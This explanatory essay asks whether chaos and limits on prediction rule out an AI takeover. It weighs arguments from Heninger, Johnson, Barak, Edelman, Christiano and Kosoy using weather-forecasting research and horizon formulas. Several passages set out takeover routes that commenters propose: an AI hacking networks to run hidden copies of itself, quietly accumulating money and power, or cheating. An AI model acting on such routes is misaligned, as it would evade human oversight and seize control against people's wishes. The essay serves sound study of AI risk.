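# Do limits on prediction that bind humans and AI alike leave an AI's advantage intact?

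## What does it mean to say that unpredictability limits an AI?

In writing on AI risk, a takeover scenario describes how an AI system could gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes. In many of these scenarios, the AI makes a plan, hides it for as long as necessary, and then carries it out. Some critics object that the world is too chaotic for such plans. They argue that no mind can predict what a market, an army or a crowd will be doing in two years, so greater intelligence gives little advantage. The usual reply is that humans face the same limits, and that the AI only needs to do better than its opponents. Judging between these arguments requires a few definitions.

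The AI would have to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book on superintelligence, calls a decisive strategic advantage. A project has this advantage when its lead in technology and other respects is large enough for it to achieve complete world domination. The definition is about the gap between one party and all the rest, and it doesn't require the holder to have a particular level of intelligence or to know what will happen next.

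How large the gap must be depends on the rivals. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the EA Forum, notes that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may be harder to achieve than the power to destroy, since the holder may also have to withstand later attacks.

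Historical examples tend to be disputable. In an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject (KatjaGrace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*), one member proposed the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in each of which a few hundred men defeated a state of millions. Others replied that many local rebels had joined the Spaniards, and that European diseases, which nobody had planned to use, had helped them win. Superior technology and luck both contributed to those victories, and it is hard to say how much each did.

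### Chaos and the prediction horizon

Chaos has a narrower meaning in mathematics than in ordinary speech. A system is chaotic when small errors in estimating its present state grow exponentially, so that detailed forecasts fail after a finite time. This can happen even when the system follows simple rules that people know completely.

Weather is an everyday example. Forecasters' measurements of the air's temperature, pressure and motion are slightly off and have gaps between them, so a computer simulation that starts from them drifts away from the real atmosphere. Tomorrow's forecast is barely affected, next weekend's may put the rain in the wrong county, and some weeks out the simulated storms bear no relation to the real ones.

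Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for the research organisation AI Impacts, point out that when errors grow exponentially, shrinking the initial error extends a forecast only logarithmically. If errors double every five days, each halving of the initial error adds five days to the forecast, so an initial error a thousand times smaller would add only about fifty days.

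The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a simple baseline such as the historical average. Meteorologists have measured it. *Living with the butterfly effect* (Buizza, Leutbecher and Thorpe, 2015) describes a test that compared a year's forecasts from the European weather centre ECMWF with the spread of outcomes that past years would suggest. The horizon was the point where the forecasts stopped doing significantly better than that spread.

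The horizon for weather forecasts depends on what is being forecast. For air temperature about a mile up, smoothed over areas of some 170 kilometres, the horizon in the northern hemisphere was 23 days for near-instantaneous values and beyond 28 days for eight-day averages. In the southern hemisphere it was 16.5 and 25 days. Very detailed forecasts lost their skill in under ten days, while forecasters could predict monthly sea-surface temperatures in parts of the tropical Pacific up to a year ahead. Heninger and Johnson write that weather simulations become useless after about 10 days, which is right for fine local detail but wrong for averages. Buizza and colleagues warn that skill close to the horizon is very small, so a forecaster who still beats the historical average on day 22 may not beat it by enough to matter.

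The atmosphere's own limit on prediction is less settled than the customary figure of two weeks suggests. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) searched for the starting conditions that would make GraphCast, an AI weather model, reproduce the weather that followed. Across 732 starting times in 2020, the corrected conditions cut the error at day ten by 86 percent on average. In a subset of 61 cases, the forecasts kept some skill to day 33. But the search used the later weather as its target, so no forecaster could have run it at the time, and Vonich and Hakim leave open whether anyone can find such starting conditions in advance. When they gave the corrected conditions to a second model, Pangu-Weather, the error fell by at most 21 percent, which suggests that part of the correction made up for GraphCast's own faults.

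Another reason for caution is that slow error growth inside an AI weather model does not measure how far ahead the real atmosphere can be predicted. AI models match or beat physics-based ones on the usual scores, yet tiny disturbances do not grow explosively in them as they do in physics-based simulations. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces both facts to training data that leave out small, fast motions. When the researchers switched from the 24-hour-step version of Pangu-Weather to the one-hour-step version, something like the butterfly effect appeared, and the span of skilful forecasting fell from 9.3 days to 2.0. Such models are still useful because they forecast large patterns well.

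### Ignorance and noise

The word "unpredictable" covers two different situations. Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, contrast the return of a comet with the roll of a die. Better measurements or a better model can correct an error in the comet's predicted date, but even someone with a perfect theory of dice can expect to guess only one roll in six correctly.

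They put the distinction into a small model, s = f(q) + ε, where s is a competitor's success, q is skill, f(q) is the success that this skill brings on average, and ε is luck. The share of variation that remains among equally skilled competitors is then

F = E[Var(S | Q)] / Var(S).

F is the share of the variation in success that is due to luck rather than skill. If F is 0.6, even a perfect judge of skill could account for only 40 percent of that variation.

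The noise term ε is the part of an outcome that no competitor's skill or information determines. It can come from thermal jitter, quantum events, or chaos that amplifies errors too small for anyone to measure. If only one side does not know something, that is a difference in information, not noise. For example, a general whose drone can see the troops behind a hill has more information than a general who cannot see over it.

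This line is hard to draw in practice. Martin and colleagues tried to draw it for one social outcome, how many times people share a message on Twitter. With extensive data on users, content and past performance, their best model explained less than half of the variation. In simulations, a forecaster who knew everything in advance could predict much more accurately, but small errors in estimating the quality of what was shared sharply reduced that accuracy. The researchers concluded that their best model was already close to the realistic limit.

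Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, split forecasting error into four parts: a wrong model, poor or missing inputs, poor measurement of the outcome, and a remainder that is truly random. Research can shrink the first three, but nobody can observe the remainder separately, so nobody can say how much of today's error is random. On their view, an outcome is unpredictable only relative to some body of information. The amount of randomness left also depends on the question, such as whether a person will have a child or when they will have one.

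Yan and Rahal's point weakens the critics' case but does not prove the other side right. Human failure to predict something does not show that an AI with better sensors, more data or a better model would also fail. It also does not show that such an AI would reduce the remaining error. A ceiling on prediction can be proved for a few clean systems, but Heninger and Johnson concede that most systems people care about are messier, which makes inherent unpredictability harder to prove.

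### Headroom in three games

Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best performance possible. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page that accompanies the essay, compares three games.

People already play tic-tac-toe about as well as it can be played. Almost everyone learns as a child how to force a draw, and no intelligence can improve on that against a competent opponent. In chess, people are far below the best possible play. The best programs have been stronger than the best human since 1997, which shows that there was room for improvement above the champions, though not how much. Neither people nor AI can do well at planning a pinball shot many bounces ahead, because the ball's path among the bumpers is chaotic. Heninger (2023) calculates in a separate post that no intelligence could predict the path past about a dozen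 bounces. An AI therefore has no room to outperform people at tic-tac-toe because the game is easy, and very little at long-range pinball planning because the task is close to impossible.

A low ceiling on predicting the ball does not imply a low ceiling on playing pinball, and much of the later dispute depends on this distinction. Heninger describes how professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to them, which keeps it out of the part of the table where nobody can predict its path. AI Impacts adds that a machine could also outperform a person by reacting faster. A commenter on *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the forum copy of Heninger's post, objected that a proof about an idealized table with no player sets no ceiling on a player's skill. The commenter is right about the logic, because the proof only rules out planning the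 long sequence of bounces, which good players do not do.

### What Heninger and Johnson claimed

Their claim is narrow. They consider a mind that has as much memory and computing power as one likes but still has to obey physical law. Such a mind cannot know the present exactly, because quantum mechanics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and in a chaotic system that uncertainty grows until it makes the forecast useless. Some predictions therefore have a limit that no amount of intelligence can overcome, and extra intelligence brings diminishing returns on tasks that depend on those predictions. They think it likely, though unproven, that some important aspects of human behaviour are unpredictable in this way. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to gain precise, long-term control over a particular person.

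They do not claim that intelligence becomes useless, and they write that there are "undoubtedly many tasks" with ample room to outperform humans. The statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable even when the details are not. For example, we can predict a place's climate but not its weather next month. They allow that a superintelligence could be better than people at finding such statistics, and they give no argument that an AI could not take over. On the companion page, AI Impacts discusses an argument by Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman that people aided by narrow AI could hold their own against a superintelligent system. It judges this conclusion unlikely, since intelligence gives some advantage even amid chaos.

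Unpredictability is a reason to doubt one kind of takeover story. In an example from AI Impacts, an AI confined to a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and a chain of events too intricate for any human to follow ends in nanofactories that can kill everyone. Some link in such a chain will be chaotic, so no intelligence could have planned the whole chain. AI Impacts acknowledges that many people who worry about AI do not base their fears on stories like this.

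### Absolute foresight or relative advantage

A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on LessWrong complained that the essay conflated two subjects. The reader imagined an AI that could do what 10 trillion unusually smart and conscientious humans could do if they worked together at 100 times human speed. Such an AI would not be omniscient, but the reader thought it would plainly be far more capable than humanity. The reply post *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* adds that the simplest form of the argument from chaos would also rule out human planners.

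The takeover dispute depends on whether a decisive strategic advantage requires absolute foresight or only relative advantage. Absolute foresight is the ability to predict events accurately over the whole length of a plan. Relative advantage is being better than the opponent, however far both are from the best possible. If absolute foresight is required, chaos rules out a decisive strategic advantage for any AI whose plan has to run through a chaotic system for longer than the prediction horizon. If relative advantage is enough, chaos alone does not rule one out, and we need to ask which advantages survive when both sides face the same forecasting limit and whether they are large enough to affect the outcome despite the noise.

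An AI might have four advantages over its rivals that don't depend on forecasting to the end of a plan. It might have better short-range models, and so predict more accurately within the prediction horizon. It might decide faster, revising its plan several times while a human committee is still discussing the first version. It might attend to more at once. A member of KatjaGrace's reading group, considering an AI and a human competing to improve a trading strategy, expected the AI to keep more things in mind, as well as to evaluate results and revise the strategy more quickly. Finally, an AI might act in many places in parallel, so that a slight edge on each attempt adds up over thousands of attempts.

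## Does winning require seeing far ahead, or only further than the opponent?

None of these four advantages would matter if a takeover required absolute foresight. Some critics of takeover scenarios think that it does. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To take over the world, an AI would need a plan that runs for years.
2. A plan that runs for years succeeds only if the planner can predict accurately what will happen in those years.
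3. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict the world accurately years ahead.
4. So no AI can take over the world.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but there is good reason to suspect that one premise is false. As the post replying to Heninger and Johnson noted, the argument would also rule out takeovers by human planners, yet people have taken over countries without foreseeing events even a few months ahead. In January 1917, Lenin told an audience in Zurich that his generation might not live to see the decisive battles of the coming revolution. The tsar abdicated within two months. Lenin had not forecast this, but he had an organised party and a lasting aim, and by November his party had seized power in the Russian capital.

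### Can anyone predict the world years ahead?

The claim that nobody can see far ahead is too broad, because astronomers can estimate how many billions of years the sun has left. The critics need the narrower claim that the particular things a takeover depends on are unpredictable years ahead. These might include how a government would respond to a threat, or whether an employee would report something odd.

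That is plausible for many such things but hard to show for all of them. The reply post argues that the critics would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularity in the world, without also ruling out the further human discoveries that most people expect. They would also have to rule out every way of going around a chaotic system or altering it. This is a fair account of what the critics would need to prove, but it doesn't show that they are wrong. Nobody knows how much undiscovered regularity there is in politics or war, and the reply post gives no estimate.

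### Does a long plan need a long forecast?

Heninger ended his pinball post by saying that a player who cannot predict what will happen cannot plan a strategy that works consistently. Several readers answered that professional players do perform consistently well. One claimed that the best can go for days without losing a ball, until fatigue stops them. These players need to know where the ball will go between the flipper and the ramp, and again a few seconds later, but not where it will be in an hour.

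The same reader gave a simpler example. Suppose an agent can either enter an environment that nobody can predict even one step ahead or take an action that earns the largest possible reward. The agent should always take the reward, and it can do so without learning anything about the unpredictable environment, so chaos limits a planner only if the plan has to pass through it.

How hard a system is to predict does affect how hard it is to control, though another reader concluded that the two are unrelated. Pinball players succeed because the table has a predictable region and they can keep returning to it. Heninger noticed that some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and he guessed that the designers did this to bring the chaos back. A rival in a real conflict has a stronger motive to do so than a game designer. If one side is losing because events are predictable,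 it can change its routines, cut communications or do something rash. Avoiding chaos therefore works for an AI only while its opponents cannot bring the chaos back.

A proof about pinball also covers only play within the rules. The reader who gave the two-action example listed ways to get a high score without predicting the ball, such as paying a professional to play, pulling the ball around with a magnet or reprogramming the machine. Some of these are cheating, but people in a conflict do cheat, and an AI might too.

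Long plans do not always need long forecasts, because a planner can choose steps that make sense in many possible futures and correct course after each step.

### Does a takeover need a long plan?

The remaining premise is that a takeover would take years of planning. Barak and Edelman's 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, gives examples of what an AI might have to do, such as set up many companies to earn money, run successful political campaigns in several countries and build laboratories without anyone noticing.

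Some people think an AI could do without long-range planning. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* tried to answer as Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, might have. The commenter reasoned that a superintelligent AI with no advantage in long-range planning would instead choose short, simple plans in areas where it did have an advantage, such as breaking into computer networks and running hidden copies of itself on as many machines as possible.

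Another commenter suggested that an AI no better than people at long-range planning might gather money and power, because these are useful in almost any future. This would not look suspicious, since people and companies do the same. Once the AI had enough, it could act decisively without having planned the act in advance. One of the essay's authors asked why an AI would be more likely to succeed at this than human rivals with AI tools and the same ambition.

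These suggestions weaken the premise without refuting it. Breaking into a network may take days, but keeping control of it while people try to shut the machines down could take much longer. Gathering power without a detailed plan still means winning a long series of encounters with people who want the same money and influence. The AI would need to be better than its opponents at something in most of those encounters.

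### The argument that the margin shrinks

Barak and Edelman make a different argument, which the replies so far do not address. They accept, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build a powerful AI with long-term goals, but they doubt that it would be much better than people at long-range strategy.

They distinguish short-term AI, whose work people can check soon after it is done, from long-term AI, which pursues its own strategies over years. Designing a bridge is a short-term task, even though the bridge has to stand for a century, because engineers can test the design before anyone builds it. Running a company for a decade is a long-term task. Their technical argument starts with the claim that extra skill in processing information helps less the further ahead a decision reaches.

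The argument starts from the prediction horizon. A sophisticated forecaster can beat a simple rule of thumb by a wide margin at short range, but it has no advantage beyond the horizon.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a rule of thumb misses by 10 points on average. When forecasting next week, a human expert misses by 6 points and an AI by 2. When forecasting three years ahead, the expert misses by 10 points and the AI by 9.9, so the AI's forecast is hardly any better even though the AI is still far more intelligent.

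Barak and Edelman draw this as a curve, which they call a cartoon. The skill needed for a nearly perfect forecast rises at first, because more distant events are harder to predict. Beyond a certain range the event becomes unpredictable, and a simple rule that anyone can apply works as well as any other method. Headroom is therefore largest at middle distances and close to zero at long ones. They compare this with the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to forecasters to skip questions that are too easy or too hard and work on those in between, where effort helps most.

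Barak and Edelman base the curve on weather forecasting and, more loosely, on economic forecasting, and did not measure it for business, war or politics. They say they mean chaos only in the sense that small differences at the start can have large effects later, not in its full mathematical sense. Their general idea is plausible, but the curve could level off after weeks in one field and decades in another, and the argument depends heavily on how far ahead that happens.

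In the discussion, Barak said he could imagine an AI that was ten times better than he was at proving theorems. He was not at all sure that an AI could be ten times better than Joe Biden at being president, mostly because he did not think that processing information was what held presidents back. He claimed only that an AI chief executive would not dominate human executives the way chess programs dominate human players, not that it would be worse than them.

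Barak and Edelman's position differs from the view that nobody can plan a takeover, although people defend both by talking about chaos. The usual reply, that the AI only has to do better than people, works against the claim that planning is impossible, because it shows that winning doesn't require perfect foresight. It doesn't work against Barak and Edelman, because their argument starts from the limit that humans and AI share. If both sides have to fall back on the same rule of thumb, neither does better.

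In the pinball discussion, one reader wrote that an AI doesn't need to beat physics, only humans, and that the best human player would win nearly every competition if they never became tired or distracted. This is probably true, but the advantage would come from stamina and attention. The tireless player would be no better than anyone else at predicting the twentieth bounce. A relative advantage has to come from something that still separates the competitors when neither can see far ahead.

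The advantage also has to be large enough to overcome any head start the opponent has. Another reader in that discussion pointed out that in the board game Go, where a weaker player can start with extra stones, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average one who had enough of them. An AI could likewise be better than people and still lose, though the example doesn't show whether people would have a large enough head start.

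Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of Barak and Edelman's argument but still put the chance of an AI takeover at about 10 to 20 percent. In the discussion below their essay, he wrote that AI systems would probably have their greatest advantage in short, well-defined tasks. He also shared their scepticism about an AI that outwits humanity with an impossibly elaborate plan.

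### What Swedish test scores can tell us

Barak and Edelman look for the same pattern in people. If processing information quickly were the key to leading companies and countries, they argue, leaders should come from the top 0.1 percent of scorers on tests of that ability, about three standard deviations above the average. (A standard deviation measures how spread out scores are. Roughly one person in six scores more than one above the average.) They check this using research by Dal Bó and colleagues, which gives Swedish men's average scores on the army's entrance tests by later occupation.

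| Occupation | Average score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayors | 6.2 | 0.6 | 679 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640 |
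| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 1.0 | 530 |
| Political scientists | 6.8 | 0.9 | 513 |

Doctors scored higher than the heads of the largest companies, who earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with long horizons, such as politics and running a company, demand less of this kind of skill than medicine or law. They found it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer executives, because companies that pay so much could presumably have hired them already.

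The scores can't be used to test the prediction about the top 0.1 percent. The Swedish army marked these tests from 1 to 9, with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, so a perfect score is only two standard deviations above the mean. No occupation could have averaged three standard deviations above the mean, however able its members were.

The comparison between occupations still holds despite this problem, but its results are mixed. Among chief executives, the average score rises with company size, from 5.8 to 6.2 to 6.7. Larger companies usually involve more people and longer commitments, the conditions under which Barak and Edelman expect skill to matter less. Large companies may simply be more selective, but that would suggest that they value what the test measures, or something correlated with it.

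Christiano called this the weakest point of the essay. He argued that competent chief executives are quite intelligent, even if they are not at the extreme. Different mental abilities are only loosely related, so the person with the highest test score is unlikely to be the best at everything an executive does. Experience also matters a great deal, and boards do not always choose the person who would perform best. He thought executives' high pay, above-average scores and ability to move between companies were, if anything, evidence that their abilities matter.

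Another commenter explained how leaders could have moderate scores even if more intelligence always helped. Suppose a job requires both exceptional intelligence, which one person in a thousand has, and exceptional charm, which one person in twenty has. If the two are unrelated, only one person in 20,000 has both. Companies would then often choose a charming person of fairly high intelligence over a brilliant person with no charm. Executives' average score would be modest, even though each of them would do the job better with a higher one.

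Barak and Edelman also doubt that leadership is a general talent, since Steve Jobs succeeded at Apple but failed at NeXT, the computer company he ran between his two stints at Apple. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI safety, replied that a mathematician can likewise prove one brilliant theorem and then make no progress on another. Circumstances always matter, especially against talented rivals, but a large enough gap in talent can lead to very one-sided results.

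The hardest step is inferring the difference between people and an AI from differences among people. Barak thought that an IQ of 140 was not much better than 120 for a chief executive, but he could not rule out a sudden change far above the human range, perhaps at the equivalent of 1,000. He did not expect one, because of an analogy with computers. Once a computer can run any program, it can in principle compute whatever any other computer can, and further gains come from more resources rather than a new kind of ability. Barak and Edelman think that humans passed a similar threshold long ago. Kosoy replied that one such computer can still be vastly more efficient than another. The Swedish scores cover a narrow range of human ability, so they cannot settle this dispute.

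### Growth and simple rules

Kosoy also objected to the idea that forecasts level off at all. In many chaotic systems, the possible states stay within fixed limits, as temperatures do, so a forecaster can always fall back on the usual range.

Kosoy argued that economies and technology have not behaved in this way. Economic growth and technical progress have long followed trends instead of settling into a fixed range. Physics limits how far these trends can continue, but humanity is far from those limits. In Kosoy's view, this leaves room for an AI to be better than people at long-term planning.

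Barak answered that the future can be divided into two parts. One part changes predictably, as in steady growth, and a fairly simple rule describes it best. The other is chaotic and amounts to noise over the long run. Complex rules are generally more sensitive to noise than simple ones, so over long periods the simple rule will account for most of the achievable accuracy. Barak mentioned theorems along these lines in the analysis of Boolean functions, a branch of mathematics that studies rules with yes-or-no inputs and outputs.

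Suppose a rule turns 101 observations into one answer. Each observation is equally likely to be yes or no, and each has a 1 percent chance of being recorded wrongly. If the rule is to go with the majority, it gives the same answer as it would with perfect records about 95 percent of the time. If the rule is to answer yes when the number of yeses is odd, a single mistake reverses the answer, and the rule is right only about 56 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. An elaborate plan in which every step has to go right resembles the second rule.

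Kosoy thought Barak's claim was suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. In the real world, processes run at many speeds and influence each other. Once a fast process has settled, a planner can use its result to influence a slower one. The planner can therefore start with the slow processes and work backwards to what to do now. For example, a government that wants a better-educated population in thirty years can decide how many teachers to train this year without forecasting any child's exam results.

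Barak is right that elaborate plans are fragile, but this does not show that people already have the best simple rules. Simple rules can take a long time to find. Barak and Edelman observe, in another context, that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover and that we can now teach it to undergraduates. If an AI found a simple long-range pattern that nobody else knew, it would have a long-range advantage until others learned it. Kosoy's point about growth is also incomplete. Everyone can see that economies grow, so the trend alone gives an AI no advantage. The AI would have to know something about growth that its rivals didn't, or grow faster than they could.

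### Being one step ahead

Even if Barak and Edelman are right about long horizons, an AI might not need an advantage there. One commenter wrote that being one step ahead of an adversary is often enough to defeat them and win the whole prize, such as control of a market or a region. The commenter's examples were an army that predicts the weather one day further ahead than its enemy and an investor who predicts prices slightly more accurately than everyone else.

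Something like the first example happened in June 1944. Allied forecasters predicted a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Allies landed in Normandy on 6 June. German forecasters did not expect weather good enough for an invasion, and the commander Erwin Rommel had gone home for his wife's birthday. The Allied forecasters were predicting the weather about a day and a half ahead, not how the war would end.

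The D-Day weather forecast was valuable because the Allies already had an invasion force waiting in England. They also had weather stations further west, where the storms came from, so part of their advantage was better information rather than better reasoning.

The commenter gave no evidence of how often a small lead wins everything. A one-step lead can decide a contest if whoever moves first takes the whole prize and the loser cannot recover. In other contests a small lead brings only a small gain, and the side that is behind can try again. An AI could also win many small contests in a row, using the gains from each in the next, and build a large advantage over several years without ever forecasting more than a few weeks ahead. Barak and Edelman's argument about long horizons does not rule this out. They answer that people would have short-term AI of their own, so an AI with long-term goals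 might not be one step ahead in the first place.

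## How much further ahead can a better forecaster see?

Being one step ahead of an opponent means having a longer prediction horizon, and for chaotic systems a short formula gives the length of that horizon. Let δ be the error in a forecaster's picture of the present. In a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially, so after a time t it has become

error(t) = δ e^(λt),

where e is the constant 2.718 and λ is the rate of growth, which physicists call the Lyapunov exponent. If λ is 0.1 per day, the error grows by about 10 percent a day and doubles every seven days. Let Δ be the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. The forecast stops being useful at the time T when the error reaches Δ, so Δ = δ e^(λT). Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

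T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If Δ is the typical error of a simple baseline such as the historical average, T is the prediction horizon. For a purpose that needs more accuracy, Δ is smaller and T is shorter. In *Predictability*, a review of the physics of forecasting, Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues derive the same formula and note that T depends mainly on λ and only weakly on δ and Δ.

The growth rate λ is a property of the system, so it is the same for every forecaster. If forecasters A and B want the same accuracy, A sees further than B by (1/λ) ln(δ_B/δ_A), where δ_A and δ_B are their starting errors. If A's starting error is a thousand times smaller, A sees about ten days further when errors double every day, and about ten years further when they double every year. ChaosBook (2009), an online textbook, points out that the solar system is chaotic, but astronomers easily track the planets from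 year to year because the errors grow so slowly. There is no accepted value of λ for politics or war, so we can't use the formula alone to work out whether a better forecaster would gain days or decades there.

### The pinball calculation

In the early 18th century, the philosopher Leibniz used colliding spheres to illustrate his view that a mind with enough insight could see the future in the present. Heninger uses pinball, a system of the same type, to calculate how far ahead such a mind could see.

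He simplifies the game to a ball bouncing without friction between three round discs, each 2 centimetres in radius and 5 centimetres from the next. If the ball arrives slightly off its expected path, it hits the disc at a different point, where the surface faces in a slightly different direction. The bounce doubles that difference in angle, and the actual and expected paths move further apart as the ball crosses the gap. By the time it reaches the next disc, the error is at least 2 × 5 / 2 = 5 times as large as before.

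So λ is ln 5, or about 1.6 per bounce. A reasonable Δ is 2 centimetres, because a ball aimed at the centre of a disc would miss if it were off by more than that. A forecaster who knows the ball's position to the nearest millimetre can then predict ln(20)/ln(5) ≈ 1.9 bounces. One who knows it to the width of an atom, a ten-billionth of a metre, can predict about 11.9, so measuring ten million times more precisely adds ten bounces.

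Both sides of the takeover dispute can use this result. Critics can point out that foresight grows only logarithmically, since each additional bounce requires five times more precision. Their opponents can reply that the better forecaster sees six times as far. For the first bounce or two, both forecasters know where the ball will go. From about the third to the eleventh, only the one with atomic precision knows, and after that neither does. Barak and Edelman drew the same shape, with the most headroom at middle distances.

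The sixfold ratio depends on how imprecise the weaker forecaster's measurements are. A forecaster with atomic precision can predict only twice as many bounces as a rival who measures to a thousandth of a millimetre and so can predict about six.

Heninger treats twelve bounces as a limit for any intelligence because, he argues, nobody can place a ball more precisely than the width of an atom. That seems too strict, since Heisenberg's uncertainty principle restricts heavy objects much less than light ones. A rough calculation for an 80-gram pinball gives a quantum limit on precision about ten million times finer than an atom. This would move the limit on prediction from twelve bounces to about 22, though vibrations in the atoms of the ball and the discs would probably prevent any forecaster from reaching it in practice.

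### Better measurements and better models

The formula accounts for the starting error but not for mistakes about how the system works. Boffetta and colleagues show how to include these. They took a simple chaotic model of a heated fluid, made a copy with one parameter off by 0.001, and started both from the same state. The gap between them grew to about the size of the parameter error, then kept growing at the usual exponential rate. A small mistake in the rules therefore has much the same effect as a starting error of similar size.

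The larger of these two errors determines how far ahead a forecaster can see. Suppose a pinball forecaster knows the ball's position to the width of an atom but is wrong by a tenth of a millimetre about where the discs are. The forecast will stay accurate for about three bounces. Measuring the ball more precisely would not extend it, but correcting the disc positions would add eight or nine bounces.

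This distinction matters for an AI because thinking can improve a model, but better measurements usually require instruments. A reader of *You can't predict a game of pinball* argued that an AI that learns from human documents is limited by their precision. In the reader's invented example, the documents put the risk of a medical condition between 30 and 70 percent. An AI that read everything might narrow this to between 56 and 68 percent, but would need new measurements to go further. Another reader replied that nobody knows where such limits lie. Both can be right, since existing data may contain unnoticed patterns and still lack some relevant facts.

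Better models can forecast much further ahead when the data are clean. Gilpin (2023) compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 simple chaotic systems. The best were large machine-learning models with no built-in knowledge of such systems, and their forecasts stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times. One Lyapunov time is 1/λ, the time in which an error grows 2.7-fold. By the formula, a forecast that lasts 24 Lyapunov times needs a starting error about 26 billion times smaller than the tolerable error. Records of social life are far less precise than that, so we can learn little from these results about how far ahead such a model could predict an election or a war.

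### When a smaller starting error buys almost nothing

The formula also assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, which is not true of the weather. Granero Belinchon, Bourgoin and Dubrulle (2026), in *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence*, note that early computer models of the atmosphere gave a doubling time of about five days, but that errors in smaller structures such as thunderstorms double within minutes. A thousandfold smaller starting error would gain fifty days only if errors of every size took about five days to double, so that estimate is far too high for the weather.

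*Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (Valadão, Aurell and colleagues, 2026) sets out an older argument by the meteorologist Douglas Lilly. Turbulent air contains eddies of many sizes, and smaller eddies turn over faster. An error that starts only in the smallest eddies spreads to eddies twice as wide, then twice as wide again, and each step takes about one turnover.

Suppose the largest eddies turn over in 24 hours. Those half as wide take about 15 hours, the next size down 9.5, and the next 6. However many smaller sizes we add, the turnover times sum to no more than about 65 hours. Now suppose a forecaster's errors begin in eddies a thousand times smaller than the largest. If the forecaster improves so that errors begin in eddies a thousand times smaller still, the forecast lasts only about 24 minutes longer.

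For errors in this range, Valadão and colleagues replace the logarithm with T ∝ Δ² − δ². Once δ is much smaller than Δ, reducing it further hardly changes T. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz proposed such a limit on forecasts in 1969. According to *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, in Physics Today, this unpredictability is much more severe than the chaos in his 1963 model, where a small enough starting error allows a forecast of any length. Selz and Craig report in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that, in weather simulations, tiny disturbances affect even the largest weather patterns after about two weeks.

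Granero Belinchon and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in a wind tunnel. They searched 1,000 seconds of wind-speed data, recorded 25,000 times a second, for moments when a few successive readings almost matched, then tracked how the matching stretches diverged. The gap grew exponentially at first, then more slowly, then levelled off. The closeness of the original match affected the gap at short delays but not at the longest ones. The closest matches took somewhat longer to lose all resemblance, so greater precision still gave a little more time. A few readings from one point describe a flow very incompletely, so the experiment is limited evidence about forecasts of the whole flow.

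There is also an error in the other direction. Large errors usually grow more slowly than small ones, so a formula that uses the fastest growth rate makes the horizon too short. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* corrects this by adding up the time that an error spends at each size:

T = ∫ dδ′ / (λ(δ′) δ′), from δ to Δ.

Here λ(δ′) is the growth rate of an error of size δ′. So in systems with many scales, the simple formula can understate how far ahead anyone can see and overstate how much further the best forecaster can see than a good one.

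### Averages

A forecaster who can no longer follow the details may still know the averages, as with weather and climate. ChaosBook describes the aim of chaos theory as calculating averages over all possible paths instead of following single ones.

Long-run averages can also be unreliable. Boffetta and colleagues give the example of multiplying a number between 0 and 1 by four, dropping the whole-number part and repeating. The results jump around unpredictably, but their long-run average is one half. If the rule changes only for inputs between 0.625 and about 0.708, nearly every sequence eventually settles at two thirds, so a forecaster who had learned the old average would be confidently wrong. The researchers chose this change for its dramatic effect, and they expect most small changes to leave a chaotic system's averages roughly unchanged.

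An average that everyone knows, such as the trend of economic growth, gives an AI no advantage. The AI could still gain one by noticing a change in an average before its rivals do.

### Noise without chaos

Many social processes may be hard to predict because they accumulate random shocks, rather than because they are chaotic. A running count of heads in a series of coin tosses is a simple example. If someone misrecords the first toss, the count stays wrong by one forever, so there is no chaos. But the count is still hard to predict, since it is typically about 5 away from half the number of tosses after 100 tosses and about 50 away after 10,000. A hundred times as many tosses produce only ten times the forecast error because independent shocks partly cancel, so their sum typically grows with the square root of the number of tosses.

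If each day's shock has a typical size σ, the error after t days is √(δ² + σ²t), and the horizon is

T = (Δ² − δ²)/σ².

The table compares this with exponential growth. In both columns the forecaster can tolerate an error of 10 points. Errors double every ten days in one column, while random shocks of 1 point arrive each day in the other.

| Starting error (points) | Horizon with exponential growth | Horizon with random shocks |
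|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 days | 75 days |
| 1 | 33 days | 99 days |
| 0.1 | 66 days | 100 days |
| 0.001 | 133 days | 100 days |

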